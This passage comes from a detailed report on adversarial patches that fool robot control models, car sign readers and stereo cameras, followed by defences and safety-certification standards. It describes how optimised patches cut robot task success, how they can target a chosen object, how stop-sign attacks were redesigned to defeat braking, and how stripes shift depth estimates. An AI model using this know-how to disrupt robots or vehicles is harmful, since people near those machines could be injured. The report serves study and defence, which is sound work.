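| FastWAM (used for optimisation) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 49.25% | 50.00% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26.00% |
| Mean | 96.45% | 80.85% | 38.35% | 36.80% |

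The cosine-optimised patch lowered the models' success rate by about 60 percentage points on average, and the random patch lowered it by about 16. Roughly a quarter of the damage therefore comes from having an unfamiliar sheet on the table, and the rest comes from the optimised pattern. A developer who tested only random patterns would have measured a success rate of 81% and had no indication that another pattern on the same sheet would lower it to 37%.

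The mean includes FastWAM, for which the attack was white-box. Without it, the four unseen models have an average success rate of 96.7% with no patch, 85.5% with the random patch and 37.9% with the cosine-optimised patch, so the result does not depend on the attacker's access to FastWAM. Optimisation added least to the drop in success on FastWAM, where the random patch already caused much of it. Success rates were lowest on π0, a different type of model from the one used to design the patch.

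The patch generalises well to unseen models but unevenly to unseen tasks. With the cosine-optimised patch, task success averaged over the five models was 11% on the Long suite, which supplied the optimisation images, 17% on Object, 56% on Goal and 62% on Spatial. On FastWAM's Spatial tasks, success was 58% with the patch optimised for relative size, slightly higher than the 55% with the random patch.

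In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter control with one of the older white-box patches. They rearranged its pixels at random, which kept its size and colours but destroyed the pattern. OpenVLA completed 68.75% of attempts with no patch, 69.6% with the shuffled patch and none with the original. The failures were therefore caused by the arrangement of the colours rather than their presence.

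### Choosing which object the robot fails on

The attack's effect depends on where the patch lies. When the researchers moved the cosine-optimised patch from beneath the object to fixed spots on the table, average task success rose from 37% to 73% at the centre, 80% at the lower left and 87% at the lower right. π0 was the exception, with only 50.5% success when the patch lay in the centre. The researchers did not repeat the random-patch control at these spots, so it is unclear how much of the remaining effect came from the pattern and how much from the presence of an unfamiliar sheet.

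Placement also explains part of the difference between papers. The UPA-RFAS tests used positions that avoided the objects, and success on π0 stayed at 86%. *One Patch, Many Policies* adapted the method to FastWAM and put the resulting patch beneath the objects, which cut success on π0 to 49%. TAPDreamer's patch was less effective in the same comparison. Placed in the scene as a sheet, it left success on the four unseen models within four percentage points of their results with a random patch. Both results come from one team's versions of rival methods, and the original developers might have adapted them better.

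An attacker can use this dependence on position to choose which object the robot fails to handle. Six tasks in the Long suite require the robot to move two objects in turn. The researchers moved the unchanged patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second and ran 300 episodes with each version of the patch across the five models. Only seven episodes succeeded with the cosine version and ten with the other. In 265 of the 293 failures with the cosine version, the robot still handled the first object correctly, and in the videos it usually failed while handling the second.

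This experiment had no random-patch control either, but the rival patches are a rough substitute. With the TAPDreamer pattern in the same place, the models completed 142 of the 300 episodes, so the presence of a sheet alone cannot explain the fall to seven. An attacker could disrupt the robot's handling of the cup without affecting the bowl, but could not choose where the arm goes instead.

### Real arms and real harm

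Most of this evidence comes from simulation. *One Patch, Many Policies* also reports that printed versions of both patches disrupted a real robot, but the main text gives no number of trials or success rate. Lu and colleagues tested UPA-RFAS on a real arm in three tasks, three times each, and the robot failed every time. They describe the test as qualitative.

Papers on defences provide better counts from real arms. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. In *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a patch lowered the success of a newer π0 model from 90% to 40%, in ten trials. Neither paper reports a trial with a random printed pattern, so the physical evidence lacks the control that makes the simulated comparison convincing.

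The LIBERO benchmark also measures only whether the robot completes its task. It gives the same score to a missed grasp, a dropped cup and an arm that runs out of time, so a success rate of 37% doesn't show how often the arm moved towards a person or how hard it would have hit one. Estimating the rate of dangerous movements would require a test that records them. The card-picker trials, by contrast, counted a physical event that matters for safety.

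### Defences for these models

Researchers have tried four main defences: retraining the encoder, cleaning the image, checking it against other sensors, and masking it in a way that permits a proof of robustness. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) alternates between optimising a patch and adjusting the encoder to withstand it. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of the encoder to produce the same features and attend to the same places as the original, even when the image contains a patch. Against the paper's own attack, this cut OpenVLA's average failure rate in simulation from 100% to 28.6%, though the rate was still 56.8% on the hardest suite. On a real arm, success under attack rose from 23% to 65%. The retrained model runs as fast as the original.

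RECLAIM, the defence by Zhu and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and edits the images. It looks for places away from the robot's arm that hold the model's attention for a long time. It tries several ways of greying, blurring or filling in each place, and keeps the edit that best frees the model's attention and makes its next command less uncertain. Against the white-box patch that had cut OpenVLA's success rate to zero, RECLAIM restored it to 52.9%.

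The defence lowered success on long tasks with no patch from 50% to 30%. Its full search runs once every 20 control steps and takes nearly six seconds on a high-end graphics card, which is a long pause for a robot near people. On a second model, NORA, the defence raised success under attack only from 37% to 40%. Zhu and colleagues report no test against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to get around the defence.

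CertVLA's defense rests on a proof rather than an empirical result. It masks the image at many positions, one at a time, chosen so that at least one mask will hide a patch up to a set size wherever it appears. It accepts the command from a masked image only if adding a second mask at each of the other positions in turn barely changes that command. At least one of these masks hides the patch completely, so the accepted command is close to one that the patch could not have influenced. The proof covers the commands, and it extends to success at the task only if we also assume that such commands always complete it.

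Across the four models in the CertVLA simulations, between 62% and 94% of episodes under patch attack were both successful and certified. In the ten trials on a real arm, the defence raised success from 40% to 60%, and only 30% of trials were both successful and certified. Under the main settings, the mathematical guarantee also allowed false alarms in up to half of the episodes without a patch.

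Wang and colleagues' defence uses information that a patch cannot alter: the arm's position, measured by sensors in the robot's joints, and the camera's calibration. It calculates from these where the arm should appear in the image, then compares the result with the places where the encoder's features look most like a robot. If the two disagree by more than a threshold, the defence blocks the parts of the image that contribute most to the disagreement. In simulation, it raised OpenVLA's success under attack from at most 10% to between 40% and 75%, depending on the attack and the suite, and changed success little when there was no patch. On the real arm, it detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the robot completed 16 of them.

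Wang and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA. One kept the robot's features intact, and the other included the defence's disagreement score in the optimisation. As the attacker put more weight on avoiding detection, the patch became less harmful, until it did little more than random noise. The tests covered one suite and variations of one older attack. They acknowledge that their check would miss a patch that disturbed the perception of an object without affecting how the robot appears. They did not test the patch from *One Patch, Many Policies*, which lies beneath the object the attacker has chosen.

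## Physical patterns tested on road-sign readers and stereo cameras

Researchers tested most of the robot-arm patches on models whose code is public. A commercial product may contain a different detector and additional software that an attacker cannot inspect, so a patch that works in the laboratory may fail on it. Cars are good for testing this because many read road signs with a camera behind the windscreen, and researchers can borrow or rent them. Some cars only show the sign to the driver, while others, including Teslas, can also react to it.

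*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. The researchers used altered speed-limit signs to fool a production car in real driving conditions, without access to the car's software. They did not establish how many other cars would fail in the same way.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from a list of five (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson). They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car produced which result. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed-limit signs and one read both, for a total of five car-sign pairs.

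The researchers reproduced three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They optimised each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so every car faced six patches for each kind of sign it could read. They drove towards each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Unaltered signs appeared on the display in every run.

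| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Pairs fooled, patch made on YOLOv5 | Pairs fooled, patch made on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two worked in all three, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attacks' ranking in the laboratory also did not match their ranking on the cars. FTE had the highest transfer rate, and its inventors had reported success on an unnamed production car, but it hid nothing from the four cars tested here. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate but produced one of the two successes.

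The 6.7% figure is for a patch and a car that are both picked at random. An attacker who can rent the same model beforehand will use the patch that works. The patches defeated one of the five pairs when each pair is judged by its most effective patch, and the accuracy of that car's stop-sign reader under attack is zero.

Each combination was also run only three times, and a patch that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. But if many of the patches had worked half the time, some combinations would have given mixed results, and none did. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their findings cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the researchers tested one model from each of four.

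### Signs that stay in memory

The researchers suspected that the cars' software stores a sign after detecting it. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. In every run with three of the four cars, the display behaved as if the sign were still there, even after a minute. An ordinary object tracker usually drops an object within three seconds.

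Storage makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. Divide the approach to the sign into $m$ short periods, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let $q_j$ be the probability that the patch works during period $j$. To hide a sign, the patch must work in every period. To invent one, it only has to work once:

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} q_j,\qquad P_{\text{invent}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-q_j)$$

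With five periods and a patch that works half the time, the first probability is about 3% and the second about 97%. The usual laboratory measure, which averages over all images, would give 50% for both.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied these formulas to printed stop signs they had filmed outdoors. In white-box tests on research detectors, RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of images, but its estimated success on a car with storage was only 6.6%. The corresponding figures were 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB, and 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE. When patches were transferred to six other detectors, the averages were 39.1% and 12.6%. A version of SIB that makes detectors report a stop sign that isn't there reached 64.2% in the same transfer test. The trials on the four cars covered only hiding attacks, so they provide little evidence of how easily a false sign could make one of those cars slow down or brake.

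Storage does not explain which car failed. The only car the patches fooled had storage, while the only car without storage resisted all six stop-sign patches. The formulas also treat the periods as independent, although the patch and the lighting stay the same throughout the approach. If a patch either works for the whole approach or not at all, the chance of hiding the sign in the example is 50%, not 3%.

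The low speed of the trials also made the patches less likely to succeed. Suppose a camera can detect a sign from 30 metres, storing the sign takes one second, and a patch hides it in 90% of one-second periods. At 5 miles per hour, the approach lasts about 13 seconds, and the formula gives the patch a 24% chance of success. At 25 miles per hour, the approach lasts less than three seconds, and the chance rises to 75%.

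### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A stop sign that a detector misses causes harm only if the car then fails to stop. Some of the same researchers tested whether this happens in an earlier study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). They printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them along a road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then used those detection rates to simulate a self-driving car with a tracker, a route planner and brake control as it approached the stop line at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

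The car stopped every time, although the most effective of the five combinations of attack and detector had hidden the sign in 71.2% of images. The patches worked at the wrong distances to prevent braking. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. With the SIB patch in place, the YOLOv3 detector still found the sign in 90.4% of images taken from 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker had a firm record of the sign when the car had to start braking.

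The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter. Earlier attackers had optimised over all apparent sizes of the sign equally. A car that approaches at constant speed $v$ records many images in which the sign is small and few in which it is large. If the camera takes $\eta$ images per second and has focal length $f$, and the sign has width $L$, the number of images per unit of apparent size $s$ is

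$$F'(s)=\frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^{2}}$$

The camera therefore captures four times as many images of a sign at about 50 pixels wide as at about 100. The new patches were designed around this distribution, excluding distances shorter than the braking distance, where a detection comes too late to matter. Violations rose from zero to an average of about 70% of runs. Rates ranged from 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 miles per hour, even after an extra adjustment, to 100% for the same detector at 35.

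The original result of zero was also specific to stop signs. In the same simulator, a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians caused collisions in 47% of runs without redesign and in 82% with it. The simulator may also have underestimated the original attacks, because it dropped detections independently in each image, while real misses tend to come in clusters. For example, if a patch hides a sign in 60% of images and the tracker deletes an object after six misses in a row, the chance of missing the sign in six given consecutive images is under 5% if misses are independent.

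Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test the redesigned patches on the four production cars. They selected only attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests, and the redesigned patches had not.

### Why pasted patches overstate success

Part of the gap between laboratory and road results comes from testing on a computer. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. Its program tilts a digital patch to match each sign's angle and adjusts the patch's contrast and brightness to match the light on the sign. The researchers checked the method by photographing 11 real signs in four settings each, with and without a printed patch. For comparison, they built a simple test like those common in earlier papers, which places one clean picture of a sign at a random spot in a photograph.

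A patch 10 inches square fooled Faster R-CNN on 73.1% of signs in the simple test and 39.2% in the realistic one. Both tests used white-box attacks, so the attacker's knowledge doesn't explain the gap. Lighting accounted for part of it, since a patch pasted at full brightness onto a sign in shadow has a contrast that no printed sticker could have there. Without the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and by 23 on another detector. The angle of the patch mattered less.

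The size of the overstatement varied by sign type with no clear pattern, so nobody can correct a laboratory figure by subtracting a standard amount. The inconsistent ranking in the later trials on four cars fits that finding. Hingun and colleagues concluded that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed, but in their own tests two patches of 10 by 20 inches still fooled Faster R-CNN on 82% of realistic signs. People can easily see patches of that size, yet the patches still work if nobody is there to remove them.

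### Stripes that shift distance

A stereo camera measures distance without having to recognise any object. It has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, as a finger held close to the face does when one eye closes and then the other. The sideways difference in pixels is the disparity, $d$. With focal length $f$ in pixels and a distance $B$ between the lenses, the object's distance is

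$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

To find $d$, the software takes a small area of the left image and searches along the same row of the right image for the area that looks most like it. On most surfaces one position fits best. On evenly spaced stripes, several positions fit almost equally well. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, express this as a matching cost $C$ that repeats with the spacing $s$ of the pattern:

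$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns),\qquad n=0,\pm1,\pm2,\dots$$

For a stereo camera with $fB=120$, a striped board 10 metres away has a true disparity of 12 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 8, 16 and 20 pixels fit about as well as 12, and they correspond to distances of 15, 7.5 and 6 metres. The same disparity error changes the estimated distance more for distant objects. A disparity 3 pixels too small changes an estimate of 5 metres to 5.7, but changes one of 20 metres to 40.

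In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can control which wrong distance the software computes. They attribute this control to how the cameras sample a pattern into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two images. The attack needs only a simple repeating pattern, without optimisation against a model. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, it made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer. The team also tested the Intel RealSense D435, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks that estimate depth, and a model that combines stereo images with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

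The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A widely used self-driving framework placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, and half a second of exposure was enough to trigger emergency braking. In a simulator, the attack also worked at speeds of up to 40 kilometres per hour. Unnecessary braking mainly endangers the traffic behind. The opposite error would be worse in a robot that works near people, because the robot might not slow down if it placed a person 20 metres too far away.

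Stereo cameras had failed in earlier security tests. In DoubleStar, Zhou, Yan and colleagues aimed light from two sources at ZED and RealSense cameras and made them report obstacles that were not there. A striped board is cheaper and does not have to be aimed at the lens. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, notes that the errors "can also happen naturally", for example in front of a fence with regular bars. The flaw is therefore a safety problem as well as a security problem, and a test for accidental faults could reveal it if the test included such a fence.

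Repetition alone does not always produce a large error. In one test, *DepthVanish* used a simple repeated texture on a patch 7 metres away and got an estimate of 7.1 metres, so it went on to optimise the gaps between the repeats. The two studies need not conflict. A repeating pattern adds wrong matches but leaves the right one available, and the edges of a small patch, which do not repeat, may help the software find it. The result then depends on the stripe spacing and the camera.

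Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed one that uses similarity scores to detect when repeated patterns have made the best match unreliable, so that the software can reject the false depth. The robot then needs a rule for what to do without that measurement. If the rule is to stop, an attacker who can no longer hide an obstacle can still halt the robot.

### Tracking, extra sensors and moving cameras

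These experiments give strong reasons to doubt that patches threaten working robots. Many patches work only from some angles, so a moving camera may make errors for only part of its approach, and software that tracks or stores signs removes those errors. When a small patch was tested on real signs with realistic angles and light, its success against Faster R-CNN fell by nearly half. Most published patches had no effect on cars on sale. A robot may also have other sensors, such as lidar, and paint on a surface does not change the time a laser pulse takes to return.

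Some of that protection does not extend to robots that work around people. A car can store a stop sign's position for a minute because the sign stays where it is, but people move, so a robot needs fresh detections to locate them. The finding that the T-shirt caused simulated collisions without any redesign is consistent with this difference.

A second sensor is not always an independent check. According to the University of Florida, the team found the same weakness in every kind of system it tested, including one that used lidar as well as stereo images. How many sensors an attacker must fool depends on how the robot combines them. If it stops whenever either one reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to cause a collision, but only one to cause a needless stop.

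Newer attacks also work when the viewpoint changes. In *Cheating Stereo Matching*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) optimise a texture by modelling how it looks through both lenses. The texture fooled stereo models from different viewpoints, but it has to cover the entire object. In simulation, the sheet in *One Patch, Many Policies* still worked on control models not used to design it, even though one of the robot's cameras moved with its wrist. Those models have no separate tracker that could discard a wrong detection. Nobody has yet repeated that experiment on a range of commercial robots, as Wang, Xie and colleagues did for cars, so how well these patches transfer to products is still unknown.

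### Patterns in use outside research

The documented uses of such patterns outside research are attempts to avoid surveillance. In 2016 the artist Adam Harvey helped design a textile with shapes that a computer would interpret as eyes and mouths. The Irish Times article *The fashion line designed to trick surveillance cameras* describes a later clothing line as the first to target systems that track cars.

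In the best-known recent case, Bill Swearingen, a security professional, presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern at the Def Con security conference in August 2026. The pattern was meant to defeat the cameras of Flock, a company whose devices photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen said his patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he had tried, and that the drive past a Flock camera "proved it was effective". He also plans to put the patterns on clothing, and Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* mentions a T-shirt on the project's Kickstarter page.

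Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), a fuller account published in September, reports that the camera's software was over 90% confident that the bare Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen put the threshold for saving a photograph at 75%. With the pattern on the bodywork alone, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Carscoops attributes the difficulty to the camera's use of other cues, such as wheels and heat. The article mentions no trial with a plain covering over the windows, so the optimised pattern may not fully explain the result. As with the road signs, success against open-source detectors did not reliably predict success against a commercial product.

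As of December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a malicious patch attack on a robot or a self-driving car. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a robot that fails to detect a person produces the same log entry whether the cause was a printed pattern or bad light. To identify a pattern as the cause, an investigator would need the camera images from that moment and a reason to suspect one.

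## How a robot's safety function is certified today

A patch that fools a robot's camera injures someone only if the robot then fails to stop. On many industrial robots, the stop is a safety function with its own sensor, control logic and way of cutting the power, so it does not depend on the camera that guides the work. Assessors examine it under the rules of functional safety, the engineering discipline that keeps the risk from malfunctioning control systems acceptably low. This section uses the example of a function that stops a robot when a person comes near.

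### Specifying the stop

The company that installs the robot starts with a risk assessment, which lists the ways the machine could hurt someone. ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, treats a bare arm as an incomplete machine. ISO 10218-2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the surroundings. The 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be shown to be safe for working alongside people. In the card-picker experiment, the arm had 14 built-in safety functions, but the camera, the detector and the rule for closing the gripper were part of the application.

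According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011. It also covers speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. The designer must calculate how far away the sensor has to detect the person. Suppose someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The sensor and controller take 0.2 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes steadily to a halt in 0.5 seconds. In those 0.7 seconds, the person covers 1.12 metres and the arm 0.45 metres. The sensor must therefore detect the person at least 1.57 metres away, plus a margin for measurement error. If a pattern hides the person until they are 1 metre away, the robot stops too late even though every part works as designed.

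The risk assessment also determines how reliable the stop has to be. IEC 61508 grades reliability in four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 13849 uses performance levels from PL a to PL e. SIL 2 and PL d both allow between 1 and 10 dangerous failures per 10 million hours. For driverless warehouse trucks, ISO 3691-4 requires at least PL d for the equipment that detects people (Texas Instruments, 2025).

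### Broken parts, design mistakes and limits of perception

A robot may fail to stop because of a random hardware failure, such as a broken chip or relay. These failures happen at unpredictable times, but across thousands of units their rate is fairly steady, so engineers can estimate it.

Unlike a random hardware failure, a design mistake is present in every copy of the product from its first day. If a programmer enters the wrong boundary for the protected zone, the error takes effect whenever someone walks through the missing part. No failure rate describes such a systematic fault, so assessors examine how the company wrote its specification, reviewed its code and tested the result. IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 cover both random hardware failures and systematic faults, and ISO 10218-1 relies on these standards for robots.

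A sensor can also miss a person when nothing is broken and the software follows its specification, for instance because low sun blinds the camera. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Two of its examples are particularly relevant to machine learning: a system that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, and one that reacts badly to small variations in sensor input. ISO concedes that such weaknesses could be called systematic faults. It handles them separately because ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, assumes the intended function is safe and covers only departures from it.

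ISO/PAS 8800, the *Road vehicles* (2024) specification for AI, extends both car standards to machine learning. ISO acknowledged in the draft's introduction that AI was too varied and changing too quickly for detailed requirements on what makes the remaining risk acceptable. Developers instead have to build a safety argument for each project and support it with evidence.

On factory machines, this kind of failure falls mainly under the sensor standards. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), an English draft with a Slovenian catalogue title ("Safety of machinery"), describes the older standard, IEC 61496, as clear but limited. IEC 61496 covers particular technologies such as optical sensors, typical indoor conditions, and the detection of adult body parts by shape and reflectivity. General standards such as IEC 61508 apply to any sensor, but IEC considers them to give too little guidance on whether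 the sensor will detect the right object in difficult conditions. IEC TS 62998 fills that gap, and the 2026 draft would turn it into a full standard. The draft includes sensors that distinguish people from other objects, which is the task of an AI camera.

| Why the robot fails to stop | Example | Main standards | Basis for the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | A memory chip wears out | IEC 61508, ISO 13849 | Calculated failure rate |
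| Systematic fault | A programmer enters the wrong zone boundary | IEC 61508, ISO 13849 | Development process, reviews and tests |
| Performance limit without a fault | Low sun blinds the camera | Machines: IEC 61496, IEC TS 62998. Vehicles: ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Tests under specified conditions |
| Deliberate attack | An intruder changes settings over the network | Machines: IEC 62443. Vehicles: ISO/SAE 21434 | Security assessment |

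An adversarial patch does not fit neatly into any row because it is a deliberate attack that works through a performance limit. The camera and software run normally and still produce the wrong answer.

### What the failure rate counts

In June 2026 the certification company exida approved an ultrasonic sensor without AI, made by the Norwegian firm Sonair, for SIL 2 and PL d. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) defines the safety function as detecting people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protected zone, and then putting the machine into a safe state. The sensor does not have to tell a person from a box to perform this function.

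exida gives the failure rates per billion hours. Dangerous failures that the sensor's self-tests catch occur 2,801 times, and those that the self-tests miss occur 150 times. Together that is 2,951 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in about 39 years of running. The self-tests catch 95% of them, after which the machine can stop safely. The remaining 150 per billion hours, or $1.5\times10^{-7}$ per hour, amount to one in about 760 years.

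The sensor is only one part of the stop, and exida requires the machine builder to repeat the calculation for the complete function. If a failure in any part can prevent the stop, the rates add up:

$$\lambda_{\text{stop}}=\lambda_{\text{sensor}}+\lambda_{\text{controller}}+\lambda_{\text{power cut-off}}$$

Suppose a robot's protective stop has a total rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, which includes $0.5\times10^{-7}$ from the controller and $3\times10^{-7}$ from the power cut-off. This total is within the range for PL d. On average, one failure occurs every 2 million hours, or about 228 years of continuous running. In a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night, one would lose its protective stop about every 12 weeks. Someone would get hurt only if they came too close before anyone noticed the failure.

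None of these figures measures how often a fully working sensor misses a person. Suppose an AI camera misses one approach in 1,000, and ten people approach the robot every hour. The camera then misses someone every 100 hours on average, which is 20,000 times as often as the hardware in the example fails. To match the hardware, it could miss only one approach in 20 million. An AI camera can therefore have a very low hardware failure rate and still miss people far too often, even without an attacker.

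### Does certification assume random noise?

The failure-rate calculations in safety certification treat failures as random, but the checks for design mistakes do not, since these mistakes cause the same error every time the right conditions arise. The common shorthand that certification "assumes random noise" is therefore only partly true.

Engineers also choose the conditions for environmental tests rather than drawing them at random. They list the conditions a sensor will probably operate in and test it under those conditions at stated strengths. The safety laser scanner in TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* had to detect people in fog, rain and snow. The IEC draft adds a probabilistic requirement by limiting how often environmental interference may cause a sensor to lose its ability to detect. But all these tests cover expected disturbances,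 so they would include a pattern optimised against a particular detector only if an engineer thought of attackers.

Safety standards mostly leave deliberate attacks to security standards. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers to ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 added cybersecurity, but only where it affects the robot's safety. The IEC draft adds requirements for hazards that arise from security vulnerabilities and refers to IEC 62443, the security standards for industrial control systems.

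The division between safety and cybersecurity is older than the current standards. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) brought together specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF. It named robustness as one of seven main challenges for certifying machine learning, but excluded cybersecurity from its scope.

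The division makes sense for attacks over a network, which call for different skills than a worn-out relay does. It works less well for patterns in the scene, such as stripes that shift a stereo camera's distance estimate. A fence with regular bars can shift the estimate this way, and the error falls under ISO 21448 because the fence is part of the vehicle's surroundings. If someone sets up a striped board to cause a crash, the camera makes the same error, but the cause is an attack. It is debatable whether the board exploits a "security vulnerability" in the usual sense, because the attacker never touches the vehicle or its network. A safety team could leave the board to the security team, while the security team regards it as a perception problem.

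There is a good argument for making the safety team responsible, because the weakness is in the model before any attacker arrives, like a bug in code. But safety engineers need a rough idea of how often a hazard will occur, and no component test can measure how often someone will put up a patch. Both arguments are reasonable, and they suggest splitting the work. Safety engineers could test whether a pattern can keep the robot from stopping at all, while security specialists judge who might use one and how to prevent it.

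### Two channels and one patch

Designers often protect an important function with two channels, either of which can stop the robot. If each channel misses one person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million approaches. In general, the probability that channels $A$ and $B$ both miss is

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)$$

Here $P(B\mid A)$ is the probability that $B$ misses a person whom $A$ has already missed. It equals one in 1,000 only if the channels are independent. If both channels run the same vision model and a patch causes that model to miss a person, the probability is close to 1, and the second channel adds almost no protection.

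Even a rare patch can greatly increase the combined miss rate. If one approach in 10,000 involves a patch that fools both channels, the rate rises from 1 to about 101 per million approaches.

Safety engineers call this problem common-cause failure, and they often account for it by assuming that a certain share of failures affects both channels at once. With a share of 2%, the two channels in the example would both miss the same 20 or so people per million. Engineers base the share on features such as separate wiring, separate power supplies and different designs. They have no comparable basis for estimating the share for patches, because an attacker looks for whatever the two channels have in common.

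### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends about stickers

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, discusses adversarial stickers directly. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report gives guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and can set requirements.

Clause 8.5 of TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of malicious input. The first kind breaks the software itself, for instance by overflowing its memory, and is left to existing IT security standards. The second kind makes an AI model compute a wrong answer while the software runs normally. The clause concludes that best practice and the existing standards for non-AI systems "are not sufficient" for this second kind. An assessor therefore cannot treat compliance with those standards as evidence that a vision model withstands patches.

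The report aims for functional safety "even in the presence of an AI-specific security threat". A note to the clause limits the report's scope by leaving out how to control the malicious act itself, for instance by keeping strangers out of the building. The note is easy to misread as excluding attacks altogether. If it excludes only control of the act, a developer who follows the report still has to ask whether the robot stops when a patch is in view.

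Two further notes warn that the properties that make a system resistant to attack can conflict with those that make it functionally safe. TR 5469 leaves such conflicts to a higher-level judgement about whether the whole system suits its purpose. The RECLAIM defence had a similar drawback, lowering a robot's success on long tasks when there was no patch.

The clause describes how stickers on objects can cause large errors, and calls the practical use of adversarial examples very likely because they tend to work across different models. The evidence from products does not support so strong a conclusion, since most of the published sign patches had no effect on the four production cars. The clause also states that the risk depends heavily on the camera and the image processing around the model. It advises developers to evaluate the effect on safety first and then decide how much protection the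 system needs.

The clause lists several defences that alter or clean the image before the model processes it, and notes that attacks have defeated two of them, MagNet and Defense-GAN. A developer who relies on altering the image should test that defence against Expectation Over Transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. The clause warns that combining several different models does not always give enough protection. But it does not specify how large a patch the tester should allow, how much the tester should assume the attacker knows, or what share of attacks the system must withstand, so two developers could follow it and run tests of very different difficulty.

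TR 5469 permits developers to leave out protection "if the only possible victims coincide with possible attackers". This exemption is easy to understand for a locked robot cell with a single operator, who could use a patch only to hurt themselves, but few workplaces are that simple. In the card-picker experiment, the person at risk was the one holding the card, but someone else could have prepared it.

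Clothing is a harder case. A warehouse worker might wear a T-shirt with a pattern meant to foil surveillance cameras, like the one planned by the security professional who covered his Toyota. That worker would be both the victim and an unwitting "attacker". Machine safety normally protects people from their own foreseeable mistakes, and ISO 10218-1 expressly includes foreseeable misuse. Developers should therefore apply the exemption only where nobody is likely to bring in such a pattern by accident.

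### The case for safeguards without AI

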